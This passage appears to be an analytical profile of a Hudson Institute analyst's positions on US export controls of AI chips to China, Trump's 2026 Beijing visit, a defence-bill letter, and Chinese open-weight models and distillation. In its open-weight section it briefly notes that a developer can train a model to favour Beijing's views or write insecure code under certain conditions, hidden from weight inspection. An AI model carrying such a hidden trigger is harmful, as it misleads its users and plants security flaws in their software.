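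Brookings, another Washington think tank, defended the H200 decision on different grounds, arguing that the critics' fears made sense only if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close. It claimed that progress had reached a plateau, so strict controls might achieve little and would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the claim of a plateau was wrong. Even if progress had stalled, the argument would have done little to answer Sobolik's case, because the military uses he describes do not require superintelligence.

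### Trump's visit to Beijing

In May 2026 Trump travelled to Beijing with a group of American executives. Just before the visit, Sobolik wrote in *America's Trump card in China* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) that Trump should expect little from trade talks, because Xi had spent years making China less reliant on foreign companies. Sobolik wanted Trump to keep valuable technology away from Chinese competitors and to use his bargaining power to free political prisoners.

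Sobolik thought some of the executives' requests could require significant concessions from the United States. Micron, which makes memory chips, wanted relief from Chinese restrictions, and Xi might ask Trump to lift controls on Chinese memory companies in exchange. Coherent makes optical transceivers, which carry data between the processors in an AI data centre. Sobolik suggested that Trump consider whether to allow their sale to Chinese companies at all. He called Elon Musk the "wild card" of the delegation, because Tesla had opened a showroom in Xinjiang and Musk had repeated Beijing's line on Taiwan.

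Huang was not on the published list, and Sobolik thought this might mean that the White House had lowered its expectations. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Huang joined the trip at the last minute. Sobolik told ABC News that national security might clash with Tesla's and Nvidia's efforts to break into the Chinese market, according to Hudson Institute's summary of the interview, *The Elon Musk Factor of Trump's Trip to China* (2026).

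Trump had already promised to raise the cases of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong media owner, and Ezra Jin Mingri, a pastor. Sobolik added three more prisoners, the Uyghur doctor Gulshan Abbas, the pastor Gao Quanfu and Gao's wife, Pang Yu. Besides giving a moral reason, he argued that the party fears its own people, so publicity for its prisoners puts pressure on it where it is weakest. In his book, he justifies interference with the Great Firewall in much the same way.

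He also argued that requests for market access strengthen Xi because they make Trump the one asking for concessions. But releasing a prisoner is also a concession, and Xi can demand something in return. Sobolik did not explain why embarrassment over prisoners would influence Xi more than the threat of tariffs.

Sobolik also moderated discussions on the subject at Hudson. On 16 March 2026, he and Olivia Enos moderated one about political prisoners in China. The speakers included Michael Kovrig, a Canadian whom China had held for nearly three years. On 7 April, Sobolik and David Feith moderated another about foreign risks in the supply chains of American telecommunications networks.

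After the summit, Sobolik called its economic results "a sideshow" in *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute. China had agreed to buy about 200 Boeing aircraft, fewer than the market expected, and to import more American farm goods. Sobolik credited Trump with doing more in his first term than any other president to correct China policy, but thought that in his second term Trump was chasing a trade deal while Xi was trying to win a cold war.

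His main example was the trade war of April 2025, when Beijing answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and many weapons. Sobolik considered whether Trump had deliberately provoked Xi into imposing these restrictions early, which would have given America time to find other suppliers before a crisis over Taiwan. He concluded that Trump had probably not expected them, since the tariffs were aimed at the whole world and the administration presented them as a China policy only afterwards. He did think the tariffs had a sound basis, because exports make up nearly a fifth of China's economy.

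Sobolik wanted the United States to reduce its dependence on China before the next crisis. He argued that it should stockpile drug ingredients, cut investment in Chinese companies with military links, and rid data centres and other infrastructure of "kill switches", components that would let Beijing disable equipment remotely. He also wanted it to refuse all licences to export advanced AI chips to China. He cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would need until the end of 2027 to match the chips Trump had approved, and objected to "solving problems for our adversary that it cannot solve for itself".

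### Chips, machines and the defence bill

A month later, he and 21 others asked the leaders of Congress to put five measures into the annual defence bill. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), dated 17 June, has Sobolik's name first among the signatures. The measures would

- let Congress review exports of AI chips, as it reviews arms sales;
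- stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through cloud services;
- require a way to verify where advanced chips are, so that smuggling is easier to detect;
- bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones;
- penalise Chinese companies that copy American AI models.

The fourth measure concerns lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. During Trump's first term, the US persuaded the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China. But China still has older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Huawei relies on to make less efficient but capable chips. The signatories wanted allied governments to restrict DUV machines too.

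This is Sobolik's answer to the claim that bans speed up China's own chip industry. Hale (2026) reported findings to that effect in September, in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. A ban gives Chinese companies a captive market at home, but they will struggle to supply it if they cannot get the machines. The reply is coherent, but it depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments giving up valuable sales and on Chinese engineers taking a long time to develop their own machines. Sobolik cited an estimate that Huawei was about eighteen months away from matching the H200. Nvidia will have moved on to newer chips by then, so refusing to sell the H200 would gain time but not settle the contest.

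On 25 June, Sobolik interviewed two Republican sponsors of the measures at Hudson, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Representative Brian Mast of Florida. Mast had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill for congressional review of chip exports, in December 2025, according to Senator Jim Banks (2026). The transcript, Hudson Institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026), mostly records the politicians' views, but Sobolik revealed some of his own in his questions.

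He asked Banks about Nvidia's argument that lost sales mean less money for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Banks answered that the companies were doing well and should serve American customers first. Mast accepted that Huang might be able to beat Huawei in the Chinese market, but said that China would then have all the computing power it needed. He added that Lockheed Martin could earn more for research by selling F-35 fighters to China, but that nobody proposes that.

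Sobolik had given his own answer a few weeks earlier in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, a reply to Neil Chilson's opinion article against the AI OVERWATCH Act. He accused Chilson of ignoring the trade-off between security and business with adversaries. He also quoted Huang's boast in February that demand for computing was "growing exponentially", as evidence that the controls were not doing Nvidia much harm. That addresses the worry about Nvidia's research budget, but not the worry that Huawei's grows when Chinese customers have no other supplier.

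In other questions at the event, Sobolik suggested that chip controls would not be enough. He said Beijing seemed to have a plan to win even without the best chips, by putting AI into factories and products faster than the United States. He thought China was ahead in robotics by many measures and feared a repeat of Huawei's success in 5G mobile networks, where a "good enough" product at an artificially low price won customers around the world. He had already written a memo on the robotics race, which he presented at the Hudson Institute event *Countering Communist Cyborgs*. Mast admitted that he had no solution to the way China cheaply combines civilian and military technology. When Sobolik then asked how to promote American robotics and drones, Banks pointed to higher defence spending.

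Sobolik told his guests that biotechnology worried him most. They had repeatedly discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security holes in software, and he imagined a comparable leap in biology. In his "nightmare scenario", China deliberately releases an engineered pathogen while controlling the research and supply chain for the vaccine. He offered no evidence that Beijing plans to do this. His more modest point, that China is drawing drug research and production away from the United States, does not depend on such a plan.

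He also asked about Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety and has compared this to Ronald Reagan's arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Banks said Reagan had negotiated from strength. Sobolik did not give an opinion.

### Open-weight models

By August, Sobolik had turned from chips to the AI models that run on them. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Most leading American companies keep their weights secret and charge for access to their models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download the models, modify them and run them on their own computers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and many American businesses use them because they are cheap.

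In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly copying technology from Anthropic through distillation, which means sending huge numbers of questions to a strong model and training a cheaper model on the answers. Sobolik (2026) wrote in *America's NIMBY Problem with China*, an essay of 20 August for the Civitas Institute, that Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the cost. He argued that if free Chinese models can do most of what expensive American ones do, American AI companies may lose the income that keeps them ahead.

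Two days after the accusation, more than 200 technology companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models. They said such models make AI more accessible and adaptable, and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against distillation instead of sweeping restrictions. Huang said Anthropic could treat distillation as a breach of its terms of use and sue. Sobolik replied that occasional lawsuits would not deter companies backed by the Chinese state.

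The title of his essay refers to "not in my backyard", residents' opposition to building projects near their homes. Sobolik thinks American companies treat China policy the same way, supporting toughness in general but resisting any measure that would cost them money. He recalled that Nike and Coca-Cola reportedly lobbied against the law on Uyghur forced labour in 2020, and he criticised Apple for wanting to buy memory chips from CXMT, which the Pentagon had designated a Chinese military company. He traced the habit to the "Hamiltonian" tradition, the historian Walter Russell Mead's term for the American belief that trade brings peace as well as wealth. Sobolik granted that trade with China had made Americans richer and that the case for admitting China to the World Trade Organization had been defensible at the time.

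He proposed three responses for the government. It should fully enforce the chip controls, including against Chinese companies that use American cloud services or buy through subsidiaries. It should punish distillation with sanctions that outweigh the gains. Because distillation is hard to detect as it happens, the government should also consider banning Chinese open-weight models in the United States. On John Batchelor's radio show later that month, he called for such a ban, according to the Hudson Institute's *China's AI Theft Threatens America's Edge in the AI Race*.

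The chip proposal has the best support. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, cited reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the reports are correct, one of China's best AI companies still needed American hardware, as Sobolik maintains, and got it without much trouble.

His case for the ban is weaker. He compares Chinese models to Huawei's 5G equipment, which the first Trump administration treated as a threat to military and civilian networks. But Huawei maintains and updates its equipment, whereas a company that downloads Kimi K3 can run it on its own machines without sending anything to China. Some risk remains, because a developer can train a model to favour Beijing's views or to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and users may not be able to detect this by inspecting the weights. That would be a good reason to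 keep Chinese models out of government and critical infrastructure. Sobolik does not say how a general ban would work, and it would be hard to enforce because people can copy, alter and rename the files. He admits that it could threaten thousands of small American businesses that depend on free or cheap models.

### Tighter rules in late 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced chips in third countries' data centres. Kurland (2026) examined the rule for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. The letter Sobolik signed in June had asked for action on such remote access, but so had many other people, and there is no evidence that he influenced the rule.

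Nvidia was in serious trouble by then. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported on 4 December that Huang had lost his post and returned to it, and that Congress had called him to a hearing. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged lawmakers to close the remaining loopholes. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

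*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cited a CNBC report that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could widen the American lead in AI through 2027. Chinese analysts quoted in the article accepted that tighter controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power, but thought Chinese demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips.
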